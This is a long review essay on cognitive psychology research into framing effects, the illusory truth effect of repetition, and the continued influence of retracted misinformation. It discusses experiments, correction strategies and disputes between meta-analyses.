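Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that many framing effects should not be removed, because speakers do not choose their words at random. In one of their experiments, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both held the same amount, and were then asked to put either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on the edge of the table. Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full. In another experiment, people were more likely to describe a research team's record in terms of its successes if they knew that the team was outstanding.

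A listener can learn something from a speaker's choice of frame. A doctor who says that 85% of patients survive probably thinks this is a good rate, and one who mentions the 15% who die may know of a better treatment. The two statements are logically equivalent but do not convey the same information. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage, and argue that a listener who ignores it discards evidence.

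A 2017 study by Lim Leong and colleagues, which McKenzie and colleagues describe, tested whether such inferences could produce a framing effect. People valued a basketball player more if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60% of shots". A second group guessed how a typical player would perform, and guessed lower after reading about the shots this player made than after reading about those he missed. A third group saw both percentages, along with one of these guesses about the typical player. They valued the player more when they saw the lower guess, which reproduced the first group's difference even though everyone saw the same description of him. People who knew a lot about basketball, and so did not need to guess, showed a much smaller framing effect for the player but the usual one for a medical treatment.

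If inference is the cause, it matters what the opponent points out. Saying that the doctor could have quoted the death rate only draws attention to the doctor's choice not to. Saying that a coin toss determined the wording should work much better, because a random choice carries no information. In another experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, people read that a doctor could describe a treatment by its success rate or its failure rate, and saw a pie chart of the results. Just over half thought it would be in the patient's interest to let the doctor's choice of words influence her.

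McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that information leakage does not explain the disease problem. Each version describes both programmes in the same terms, and nobody has shown why describing outcomes as lives saved should suggest that the certain programme is better.

David Mandel offered a different explanation in 2014. In everyday speech, "200 people will be saved" often means that at least 200 will be. On that reading, the certain programme is better than the gamble when at least 200 people will be saved, and worse when at least 400 will die. The two versions would then be different problems, and most people would be answering each correctly. Mandel found that the framing effect disappeared when the options said "exactly" and returned when they said "at least". Anton Kühberger had found in 1995 that it also disappeared when the certain option stated both outcomes, with 200 people saved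 and 400 not saved.

What people took the words to mean probably explains some of the original effect, but it cannot explain all of it. McKenzie and colleagues note that people also reverse their preferences between gambles for money, where nobody would take a sure gain of a stated sum to mean that sum or more. In 2016, Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin used examples and quizzes to teach people that the unstated part was simply the remainder, and still found robust framing effects.

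### Preferences that nobody has settled

The usual argument that framing effects are errors assumes that one programme must be better by a person's own standards, so anyone who switches when the description changes has chosen wrongly at least once. McKenzie and colleagues reply that people's standards may not be precise enough to make either one better.

Suppose someone choosing a flat thinks a point of quiet is worth between two and three points of space, but has no more exact view. One flat scores 5 for quiet and 5 for space, and the other scores 4 and 7.5. If quiet counts double, the second flat wins by 15.5 to 15. If it counts triple, the first wins by 20 to 19.5. Someone exactly indifferent between the flats would choose the first if it gained 0.2 points of space, but this person would still be undecided. They can choose one flat after reading an advertisement about quiet and the other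 after one about space, and neither choice conflicts with their values. They might be just as undecided about whether saving 200 people for certain is better than a one-in-three chance of saving everyone.

José Luis Bermúdez goes further in work from 2020 and 2022, arguing that some decisions involve values that really conflict, and that a rational person should be able to view such a decision through several frames and compare what each reveals. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate this with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who could leave to fight the Nazis or stay at home with his mother. Someone who sees the choice only as a matter of patriotism, or only as a son's duty, overlooks one of the values at stake. But Bermúdez does not explain the disease problem this way, and being able to move between frames is different from following whichever one a speaker supplies.

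Whether people endorse their own inconsistency is relevant to this dispute but does not settle it, since they could be wrong about that too. The evidence is also mixed. In a 2022 study of other rules of rational choice, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck found that most people wanted to follow the rules and often revised choices that broke them.

Incomplete preferences cannot justify every framing effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, while 3% did the opposite. The popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10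 better whatever happens. A similar version with real payments produced much the same pattern.

McKenzie and colleagues accept that combinations like this one are errors but doubt that many arise outside the laboratory. In this case, at least, redescribing the options can prove that the popular choice is wrong. When Tversky and Kahneman added up each pair before showing the combined options to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one.

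## Repetition and the feeling of truth

Repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to people who get the answer right when tested. Knowing the fact may not help them reject the statement as easily as seeing the totals helped people reject the worse pair of gambles.

Hasher and colleagues chose statements that students could neither confirm nor dismiss. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) quotes two of them: "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", which is true, and "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", which is false because capybaras are rodents. Repetition raised the ratings of false statements by about as much as those of true ones.

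In later experiments, people usually start by reading a list of statements, often while rating how interesting each one is. Minutes, days or weeks later, they rate the truth of each statement in a longer list that mixes the old statements with new ones. Researchers rotate the lists so that each statement is old for some participants and new for others. The difference between the average ratings of old and new statements measures the effect of repetition. In 2010, Dechêne and colleagues combined 70 such results and found an average effect of d = 0.50.

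Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to nine times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, then asked them to rate the statements' truth a week later. More repetitions led to higher ratings, but the first exposure raised them most and each later one added less. Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, found that repetition had less influence the longer people waited before giving their ratings.

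Wanting to be right is not enough to prevent the effect. According to Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), it persists when researchers pay people for accuracy and when they receive advice from a reliable source. People also underestimate how much repetition sways them, as the bias blind spot would predict.

### Ease, recognition and matching memories

The most common explanation is processing fluency. People find a statement easier to read and understand the second time, do not notice why, and take the ease as a sign that the statement is true. This may not require conscious memory of the statement. In Pennycook, Cannon and Rand's *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (2018), people rated repeated news headlines as more accurate than new ones even when they did not recognise the repeated ones. The difference was small, 1.90 against 1.83 on a 4-point scale.

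Other explanations give memory a larger role. People who recognise a statement may think they have heard it elsewhere, perhaps from someone who would know. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I’ll Tell You is True*, accept that such recollections contribute to the effect alongside fluency.

Calio, Musch and Nadarevic explain that, in the referential theory Unkelbach and Rom proposed in 2017, people judge whether a statement is true by how many matching memories they have and how well those memories fit together. Most people have no memory linking capybaras to marsupials. Reading the false statement that capybaras are marsupials creates a link, and the statement agrees with that link when they read it again. In this theory, a repeated statement is easier to read because the memories behind it are better connected.

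Several of these mechanisms may operate together. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, a 2026 study, used a diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold. Repetition made people read faster and biased them towards answering "true". When the analysis included reading time, repetition also seemed to make evidence for "true" build up faster. A person who learns about the effect could perhaps discount a feeling of ease or resist a leaning towards "true", but it is harder to see how they could discount a link in memory that they mistake for knowledge.

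### Why the feeling is often a good guide

People would judge truth less accurately if they ignored fluency altogether. Jalbert and colleagues point out that people process a statement more easily when it fits their other beliefs, when it is internally consistent and when they have encountered it before. A statement with these features is more likely to be true than one without them. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* makes a similar case with a formal model, in which believing a statement more after it is repeated makes people's beliefs more accurate if the source is credible but sometimes wrong.

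Repetition can be evidence that a statement is true, as an invented example shows. A meeting is equally likely to be on Tuesday or Thursday, and a colleague who knows the day says the wrong one a fifth of the time by a slip of the tongue. If she says Tuesday once, the chance that she is right is 0.8. If she says Tuesday again the next day, and her slips are independent, the chance rises to 0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 0.94. But if her errors come from writing the wrong day in her diary, and she reads from it both times, the second mention adds no evidence. Repetition adds no evidence in the experiments either, because the researchers choose which statements to repeat without regard to whether they are true.

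A statement can also be easy to process because of features unrelated to its truth. Reber and Schwarz reported in 1999 that people were more likely to believe a statement when its colour stood out from the background. Other researchers have reported similar effects from legible type, clear sound recordings, native accents and easily pronounced names. Jalbert and colleagues note that the effects of features like type are often weaker than the effect of repetition, and that stressing accuracy reduces them more than it reduces the effect of repetition. They cite, among others, Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello, who studied both repetition and visual contrast.

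Attempts to replicate the effects of such subtle cues have had mixed results. Henderson tried to reproduce a reported tendency to believe concretely worded statements more than abstract ones in two experiments, and found no effect large enough to be of interest. That result isn't direct evidence about legible type, but it is a reason to be cautious about small effects of presentation.

### When people know better

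In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made statements seem truer even when people knew they were false. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition would affect only statements whose truth people did not know, so that someone who knew the Pacific was the largest ocean would not come to believe that the Atlantic was. Fazio's team identified what people knew partly from norms for general knowledge and partly from a test at the end of the experiment. Reading the statements might have affected the answers to that test, but Fazio measured knowledge beforehand in a 2020 study and still found the effect.

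There are two models of how knowledge and fluency might combine. In one, people search their memory first and rely on fluency only if they find nothing. In the other, a strong enough feeling of ease makes them answer "true" without using what they know. Let K be the chance that someone retrieves the relevant fact, F the chance that fluency leads them to answer "true", and G the chance that they answer "true" when guessing. For a false statement, the models predict:

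knowledge first: chance of answering "true" = (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

fluency first: chance of answering "true" = F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose G is 0.5 and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3. If nobody knows the relevant fact, both models predict that belief in the false statement will rise from 55% to 65%. If people can retrieve the fact 90% of the time, the knowledge-first model predicts a rise from 5.5% to 6.5%, while the fluency-first model predicts a rise from 14.5% to 33.5%. Statements that contradict well-known facts are therefore the best test of which model is right.

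The fluency-first model fitted Fazio and colleagues' data better than the knowledge-first model, but *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) argues that the knowledge-first model was poorly specified. The data could not determine unique values for all its parameters. The model also assumed that people retrieve the fact that refutes a false statement as easily as the fact that confirms a true one. Confirmation should be easier, because a true statement resembles the memory that confirms it. Once revised to allow for this, the knowledge-first model explained seven existing datasets about as well as the fluency-first model.

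Two new experiments with 324 participants in total favoured the knowledge-first model. In one, 198 people rated true statements, plausible falsehoods and falsehoods that hardly anyone would believe. Repetition had an effect of d = 0.37 on the true statements, 0.25 on the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on the implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the fluency-first model fitted them poorly.

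In the other experiment, 126 students read a cue before each statement. Before reading that a helicopter is an aeroplane without an engine, for example, some read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, though neither model fitted closely. The helpful cues made answers much more accurate but did not shrink the effect of repetition, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which people do not rely on fluency once they have retrieved a fact.

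Even if people check what they know first, their knowledge does not fully protect them, because they sometimes fail to retrieve it. Researchers also disagree about whether repetition makes absurd statements seem truer. Pennycook and colleagues found no effect on statements such as "The earth is a perfect square", which 409 people rated 1.13 on average after repetition and 1.11 without it, on a scale from 1 to 6. Hassan and Barber cite a 2019 study by Fazio and colleagues that found an effect on statements of this kind. A small effect is easy to miss when nearly everyone gives the lowest possible rating.

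### Warnings before and after the first reading

Researchers can warn people about the effect of repetition itself, or only that some of what they will read is false. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016) tested the more direct warning in *Unveiling the truth*, explaining the illusory truth effect to participants and asking them to prevent it. In the first experiment, they advised participants to consider whether each statement had already appeared, but the warning did not significantly reduce the effect. In the second, they added reminders and comprehension questions, and the warning reduced the effect without eliminating it. Participants showed no sign of overcorrecting.

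Jalbert and colleagues used a much simpler warning, which told people that half of the statements were false and did not mention repetition. In their first experiment, 220 students read 36 trivia claims and, three to six days later, rated them mixed with 36 new ones. In the second, 282 people recruited online waited only 20 minutes. The table shows how many percentage points repetition added to the share of claims people rated as true.

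| Experiment and time of warning | Effect without a warning | Effect with the warning | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: before reading the claims | 18.9 | 9.0 | 0.47 |
| Second: before reading and again before rating | 30.6 | 12.2 | 0.40 |
| Second: only before rating | 30.6 | 34.5 | 1.13 |

The two groups did not differ significantly, so the figure of 1.13 does not mean that the late warning backfired. A third experiment, with 404 people, had no unwarned group, but the effect was again about 60% smaller when people received the warning before reading as well as before rating. It made no difference whether the warning said that "half" or "some" of the claims were false.

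An early warning probably leads people to question the claims as they read them. A late warning adds little, because asking people to rate whether a claim is true already implies that it might be false. Asking people to judge truth at the first reading can also help. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure on perceived accuracy of news headlines* describes an experiment by Brashier and colleagues in which repetition had its usual effect when people had first rated how interesting the statements were, but not when they had first rated how true they were. Jalbert and colleagues add that this may protect people only against falsehoods they know enough to detect.

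The early warnings led people to accept fewer of the claims they had seen before, including the true ones, but did not make them better at telling true claims from false ones. Such a warning may therefore protect a listener from some of a dishonest speaker's influence, but it will also make the listener slower to believe an honest speaker.

In *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026) replicated the main result at the University of Padua. Warning people that half the statements were false lowered their ratings of repeated statements but not of new ones. The researchers then mixed the test statements with blatantly true or blatantly false ones. People rated both repeated and new statements as more credible when the surrounding statements were true. The researchers had predicted otherwise, but they found the same pattern in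 a further experiment without a warning.

In many standard experiments, researchers tell people at the start that some statements are false, or ask them to judge truth as they read. Jalbert and colleagues conclude that the published averages therefore understate the effect of repetition in ordinary life, where false claims rarely come with a warning. The same applies to the 2025 experiments on knowledge, in which participants were told before the first reading that some statements would be false.

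### Headlines marked as disputed

A label on a particular claim gives people more information than a general warning does. In early 2017, Pennycook and colleagues tested the label Facebook was then attaching to fake news, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". In their first experiment with headlines, 949 people saw six real and six fake ones and said whether they would share each. For about half the participants, every fake headline carried the label. Participants then rated the accuracy of the same headlines, now without labels, along with 12 new ones.

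People noticed the labels, since they were willing to share 24% of the fake headlines with labels, compared with 35% without. But having seen a fake headline before still raised its accuracy rating by about 0.10 points on a 4-point scale when it had carried the label, compared with about 0.135 points when it had not, so about 74% of the effect remained. In a second experiment, the increases were 0.08 and 0.13 points, so about 62% remained. These percentages are rough because they are based on small differences between rounded averages.

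Pennycook and colleagues concluded that such labels are not an effective solution. The reduction was not statistically significant in either of these analyses, but that does not show that the labels did nothing. The analysis of the second experiment also left out headlines that people knew before taking part. When the researchers included those headlines, as they had planned for their main analysis, the labels significantly reduced the effect. The effect on fake headlines was d = 0.24 without labels and 0.06 with them, and the smaller effect could easily have been due to chance.

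The labels also lowered belief in general, so repetition could still have an effect while people became more sceptical overall. In the first experiment, people gave fake headlines they had already seen with a label an average rating of about 1.71. People who had seen no labels gave new fake headlines an average of about 1.69, so one exposure had roughly cancelled the benefit of the label.

Labelling some claims as false can also affect belief in the rest. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some fake headlines made people think the fake headlines without warnings were more accurate. Readers may assume that someone checked every headline and found no problem with the unlabelled ones. Rebutting three of a speaker's ten claims could create the same impression about the other seven, though the experiment did not test this.

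### Denials that people remember as endorsements

Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues reported a more troubling result in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (2005). They showed 32 younger adults and 32 adults aged 71 to 86 a series of health claims, such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel", each followed almost immediately by the word "true" or "false". Some claims appeared once with their label and others three times. Half an hour or three days later, people said whether each claim had been true, false or not on the list.

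After half an hour, repetition helped the older adults. They called 28% of the false claims true if they had seen the denial once, and 17% if they had seen it three times. After three days the effect reversed, with the figure rising from 28% to 40%. Younger adults still benefited from repetition after three days, with errors falling from 24% to 14%. Skurnik and colleagues suggest that after three days the older adults still found the claims familiar but had forgotten the denials, so they took the familiarity as a sign of truth.

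In a second experiment, some participants saw claims twice without learning whether they were true, and saw a label telling them only on the third showing. This is closer to an ordinary dispute, where people have often heard a claim several times before anyone denies it. Older adults later called 35% of the false claims they had seen three times true, compared with 24% of those they had seen only once, with a label. Younger adults showed no such bias towards "true".

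The idea that corrections can increase belief by making false claims more familiar became known as the familiarity backfire effect. But Skurnik and colleagues' first experiment compared three denials with one. It had no group that heard the claims without any denial, so it cannot show that denying a claim is worse than leaving it alone. The samples were also small, with about 16 older adults at each delay.

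Later evidence has not supported a general backfire effect. Pennycook and colleagues reviewed work up to 2018 and concluded that corrections and explicit warnings usually reduce belief in false claims slightly and certainly do not increase it. The labels they tested caused no meaningful backfire. These results do not directly contradict the finding about older adults, since the participants in the label tests were about 37 on average and saw each label only once. In three national American surveys, Lyons (2023) found that prior exposure affected belief in headlines more among older people, but the age differences were quite small. Those surveys measured the effect of repeated headlines, not repeated denials.

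### Repeating a claim in order to rebut it

An opponent usually has to mention a claim to rebut it, which makes the claim more familiar. The evidence suggests that this does some harm, but that the benefit of the rebuttal is normally larger. The harm should be greatest when the listener has not heard the claim before, because the first exposure has the largest effect, and one more mention adds little once a speaker has made a point several times. An opponent who raises an obscure falsehood just to refute it therefore takes more of a risk than one who answers something the judge has already heard repeatedly.

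Mattavelli and colleagues report that phrasing a claim as a question greatly reduces the effect of repetition. Someone rebutting the claim that aspirin destroys tooth enamel could therefore ask whether it does and then give the evidence, rather than repeat the claim. Stating the correct fact should also help if people search their memory before relying on fluency, because it gives them something to recall. A bare "that is false" gives them only a label to remember, and Skurnik and colleagues' older participants seemed to forget such labels. Separately, even a listener who remembers the denial may go on reasoning from the claim.

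The simple warnings worked when people received them before first reading the claims, but an opponent normally speaks after the other side has made its claims. A procedure could put a warning before the first speech, though that would make the judge more sceptical of both sides.

Repetition can also make people suspicious of a speaker. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview that stated up to seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations. Repetition made the statement more believable, but readers also saw it as an attempt to persuade them, which made them believe it less. An opponent might strengthen that suspicion by pointing out how often the speaker has repeated the claim. But if the claim is true, the suspicion makes listeners judge the facts less accurately.

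## Retracted claims that still shape reasoning

To study how retracted claims continue to influence reasoning, psychologists usually use invented news stories, which let them control what readers learn, when they learn it and who retracts it.

### The warehouse fire

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published the best-known experiments in 1994, after reporting several of them at conferences. *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992) describes one in which 64 students read 13 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse, one to a page, without turning back. Early on, the fire captain suggests that a short circuit in a closet started the fire. A police investigator then passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Later messages mention thick, oily smoke, explosions, and toxic fumes that put two firefighters in hospital.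 In one group's version, the investigator reports near the end that the closet had been empty. A second group read this correction straight after the claim, and a control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

The students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and then answered a questionnaire. Ten questions were about facts, and ten required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions and why an insurer might refuse to pay. Only the last two were about whether students had noticed any corrections. The researchers counted the answers that fitted a story of carelessly stored flammable materials. They also counted mentions of the paint or gas, except those that acknowledged the correction.

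| Group | Answers implying careless storage | Mentions of paint or gas | Recalled the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected late | 3.5 | 2.7 | 100% |
| Corrected at once | 4.0 | 3.5 | 91% |
| Never read the claim | 1.3 | 1.0 | – |

The pattern was the same when the researchers left out the few students who did not recall the correction.

Until then, the usual explanation was that people draw conclusions from a claim before the correction arrives, and cannot find them all afterwards. But the students who read the correction right away had not yet read about any smoke, fumes or explosions. They must have gone back to the withdrawn claim later to explain these events.

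That experiment had no group that read the claim without a correction, so it does not measure how much the correction reduced the claim's influence. Johnson and Seifert included such a group in a 1993 experiment with 61 students. Students who read the claim without a correction averaged 3.88 answers implying careless storage, compared with 3.40 for those who also read the correction. A third group, which read about paint and gas only as goods sold by a shop across the street, averaged 1.13. Using the third group as the baseline, the share of the claim's influence that remained after the correction was (3.40 − 1.13) ÷ (3.88 − 1.13), or about 0.83. Most of the third group remembered what the shop sold but hardly used it in their answers, which suggests that a claim has to explain something before it influences people's answers this way.

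These counts do not measure belief. Almost two-thirds of the 61 students had mentioned the flammable materials somewhere without acknowledging a correction, but only 13% blamed them when asked directly what was responsible for the fire. Some inference questions also asked only for a possible cause, so a student might name the paint and gas without thinking they were a likely one.

Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It’s false*, repeated the experiment with 44 French speakers, who divided ten points among four possible answers to each inference question. Those who had read the withdrawn claim again gave it more weight than those who had not. An earlier attempt by Saoirse Connor Desai and Stian Reimers is harder to interpret because its control group read the correction but not the claim. The correction mentioned a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas, and this group referred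 to the paint and gas as often as people who had read both messages. The correction may have removed the claim's influence completely, or it may have given the same idea to people who had never read the claim.

### Supplying another cause

In another experiment, Johnson and Seifert gave some of the 81 students a different explanation for the fire. After learning that the closet was empty, these students read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums in the storage hall.

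| What students read | Answers implying careless storage | Answers implying arson | Mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Claim, then a denial | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Claim, then a denial and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The denial alone had almost no effect on students' answers. When students also read about the rags and drums, their answers came close to those of students who had never read about the paint and gas. For answers implying careless storage, the share of the original effect that remained was (2.60 − 2.10) ÷ (4.32 − 2.10), or about 0.23.

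The last column shows that the arson explanation helped much less here. Students who knew about the arson still mentioned the paint or gas 3.25 times on average, compared with 0.29 times among those who had never read about them, a remaining share of 0.93. Some of these mentions may just be retelling, because the count includes the students' summaries of the story. Still, the arson explanation seems to have changed what students blamed for the fire without removing the paint and gas from their account of it.

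Anyone rebutting a claim should therefore say what really happened, but often they don't know. A defence lawyer may show that her client was elsewhere during a burglary without knowing who committed it. Asking the audience to think of other explanations may not help. Johnson and Seifert found in 1999 that doing so did not make a retraction more effective.

### A gap in the story, or a correction that does not come to mind

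Psychologists have two main explanations. According to the mental model account, readers build a picture of how an event happened, and a retraction removes the part that explains the rest. Paint and gas explain the smoke, fumes and explosions, but an empty closet doesn't. People prefer a complete story that is partly false to an accurate one that is incomplete. This would explain why the arson evidence helped and why students made so little use of the shop across the street.

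According to the retrieval account, which *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* also describes, the claim and its correction both stay in memory and compete. A question about explosions easily brings gas cylinders to mind but contains no reminder of the correction. The high recall rates in the fire experiments do not rule this out, because someone can remember a correction when asked about corrections and still not think of it when asked about explosions.

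Recent work supports both accounts. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026) reports evidence that people fail to update their model of the event. In an eye-tracking study, *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026), the effect was smaller when the correction reminded readers of the original claim. The reminder may link the claim and the correction in memory, so that recalling one brings back the other. This is a reason to repeat a claim when rebutting it to someone who has already heard it, even though repetition slightly increases belief.

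### Warnings about continued influence

By 2010, researchers had tried wording the retraction more clearly, repeating it, explaining how the mistake arose and asking people to read carefully, but none of this had reliably worked. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, tried telling people about the effect in advance.

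In their first experiment, 125 students read about a minibus accident. An early message said that the passengers were elderly people returning to their nursing home, and a later one said that they were not elderly. Some students received a general warning beforehand that the media do not always check facts before releasing them. Others received a specific warning that explained the continued influence effect and gave two examples. Another group received no warning but learned that the passengers were college hockey players returning from a victory party. The researchers counted answers that assumed the passengers were old, such as that they had trouble getting out because they were frail.

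A second experiment combined the specific warning with the hockey players.

| What students received | References to elderly passengers | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, no retraction | 5.06 | 1.00 |
| Retraction | 4.04 | 0.80 |
| Retraction and general warning | 3.36 | 0.66 |
| Retraction and specific warning | 2.12 | 0.42 |
| Retraction and alternative | 2.22 | 0.44 |
| Retraction, specific warning and alternative | 1.04 | 0.22 |

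The last share uses that experiment's own comparison group, which read the warning and the claim but no retraction, and averaged 4.64. All the shares are based on the assumption that people who never read the claim would make no such references. Students who read from the start that the passengers were young made none, but readers who knew nothing about the passengers might sometimes have guessed that they were old.

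The specific warning and the alternative each clearly reduced reliance on the retracted claim more than the bare retraction did. The benefit of the general warning was not statistically significant overall, but it was among students who remembered the retraction. Warned students did not write noticeably less or remember fewer facts, so the warning did not simply make them more reluctant to answer. Even with the warning and the alternative together, 17 of 42 students relied on the retracted claim at least once.

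The timing of a warning seems to matter as much as it does for repeated statements. In 2024, Buczel, Siwiak and colleagues reported two experiments with 337 participants in total. Warning participants before they read the claim reduced their reliance on it. Those warned between the claim and the retraction, or just before the test, relied on the claim about as much as those who received no warning. They may have already built the claim into their understanding of events.

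Even the forewarning lost some of its effect in the week after the first test, and people relied on the claim more, although they still remembered the retraction. Buczel, Siwiak and colleagues (2025), in *Do the protective effects last?*, studied whether combining an alternative with a forewarning protects people for longer. They attribute the relapse to people using the claim in their reasoning again, which they call reliance regression, rather than to people believing it again.

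In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, people found corrected false headlines somewhat more believable after a delay than immediately after the correction. Corrections that gave both the false detail and the true one lasted best. Even after the delay, every kind of correction left people believing the headlines less than if they had seen no correction.

### Explaining why a belief persists

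In a 1975 study, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, gave them random scores, and then told them the scores were random. Students who had received high scores still thought they were better at the task than students who had received low ones did. Psychologists call it belief perseverance when a belief survives the discrediting of the evidence that produced it. The study also found that explaining belief perseverance to the students afterwards can reduce it. *Enhancing misinformation correction* distinguishes belief perseverance from the continued influence effect seen in the fire experiments, where people reason from a claim even if they would reject it when asked directly.

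Some of the students received a fuller debriefing, which also explained how a first impression can survive after people learn that its basis was false. This generally eliminated students' mistaken beliefs about themselves. A student who thinks she did well might credit a gift for reading people, and that explanation still seems plausible after she learns that her score was false. The fuller debriefing gave students a reason to distrust such explanations.

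This result can be reconciled with the failure of late warnings in Buczel and colleagues' experiments, because Ross and colleagues' correction met more of Wilson and Brekke's conditions for removing a bias. It addressed a single belief, and the students knew which score had produced that belief and in which direction it had pushed them. Buczel and colleagues' warnings were about a story in which one claim could affect many different answers. Ross and colleagues' students may also have realised what the researchers wanted to hear and rated themselves accordingly.

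### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Meta-analyses of corrections have reached conclusions that look contradictory, partly because a correction can be compared with two different things:

correction effect = belief after the claim alone − belief after the claim and its correction

persistence = belief after the claim and its correction − belief without either

If a false claim raises belief from 20 to 60 on a 100-point scale and a correction lowers it to 35, the correction removes 25 points of the claim's influence (the correction effect) and leaves 15 (the persistence).

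In 2017, Sally Chan, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues found that corrections had a large effect, but that false claims also kept a large effect after being corrected. On average, the false claims shifted people by between d = 2.41 and 3.08, the correction effect was between 1.14 and 1.33, and the effect that persisted was between 0.75 and 1.06. Dividing the persisting effect by the original shift gives a remaining share of about a third. Subtracting the correction effect from the original shift leaves slightly more than half. The two methods disagree because the averages do not all come from the same experiments.

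Three years later, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found very little persistence. The average correlation was −0.05 (a d of about 0.1 in size) and only just statistically significant. They too measured what remained after a correction, so the difference probably comes mainly from which studies each team included and how those studies measured the remaining influence. Their average also covers very different conditions. Corrections worked better when they were coherent and fitted the audience's worldview, and worse when people had heard the claim several times or the correction was delayed.

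The sharpest dispute is over whether corrections work on science misinformation. In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2023) combined 205 effects from 74 reports and concluded that debunking attempts were "on average, not successful" (d = 0.19, plausible range −0.06 to 0.43). In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) cite an updated estimate of 0.11 (range −0.04 to 0.26) and argue that the null result came from averaging two different kinds of effect.

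Chan and Albarracín had given persistence a negative sign and averaged it with the correction effect. Suppose a false claim shifts belief by m and a correction leaves a share s of that shift. If both effects have equal weight, the average is:

½ × [(1 − s) × m − s × m] = ½ × (1 − 2s) × m

This is zero when s is 0.5, so a correction that removes half of the harm appears to have no effect. The statistics blog Data Colada compares the method to assessing someone who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five pounds not lost gives zero, even though the diet had an effect.

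Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, say they never suggested that corrections had no effect. They used "debunking" to mean eliminating a misconception, and a score of zero meant that correction and persistence were equally strong. They had combined the correction and persistence effects because only 28% of the experiments reported both. The correction effect alone was d = 0.39, with a plausible range from 0.28 to 0.50. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main results from the original data and code, although some of their additional checks gave different answers. So the dispute is mostly about what the combined average means.

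Butler and colleagues are right that this average cannot show whether corrections help, and the separate figure shows that they do. The wording of the 2023 paper also misled some readers. Butler and colleagues count 18 of 52 citing papers that took it as evidence that corrections are ineffective, though Chan and Albarracín count six. But Chan and Albarracín are right that a correction effect alone does not show how much influence is left. They add that publication bias seems to favor correction studies in which the correction worked and persistence studies in which more of the influence remained, so both literatures may exaggerate their effects.

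### Good reasons to doubt a retraction

A retracted claim may reasonably keep some influence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a warehouse closet contains flammable materials. The reader then sees a report that it does, and considers this report eight times as likely if the materials are there as if they are not. The reader's estimate rises to 67%. The reader is later told that the closet was empty, but suspects that the owner might be hiding something, and so considers this message only four and a half times as likely if the closet was empty as if it held flammable materials. The estimate falls to 31%. A second reader with the same initial estimate and the same suspicion, who saw only the later message, would arrive at 5%, and neither reader would have made a mistake.

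Connor Desai, Toby Pilditch and Jens Madsen turned this argument into a formal model in 2020 and tested it on 101 people. On average, participants held the assumptions that make continued influence rational, and they lowered their trust in sources that contradicted each other, but very few individuals revised their beliefs as the model requires.

Oily smoke and explosions are odd in a building full of envelopes, so readers of the fire story have some reason to doubt the correction. They may also wonder why anyone mentioned paint and gas if there were none, a question that Bush, Johnson and Seifert (1994) raise in *The Implications of Corrections*. But the same police investigator passes on the original report and later corrects it, so a reader who trusts him should let the correction replace the report rather than weigh one against the other.

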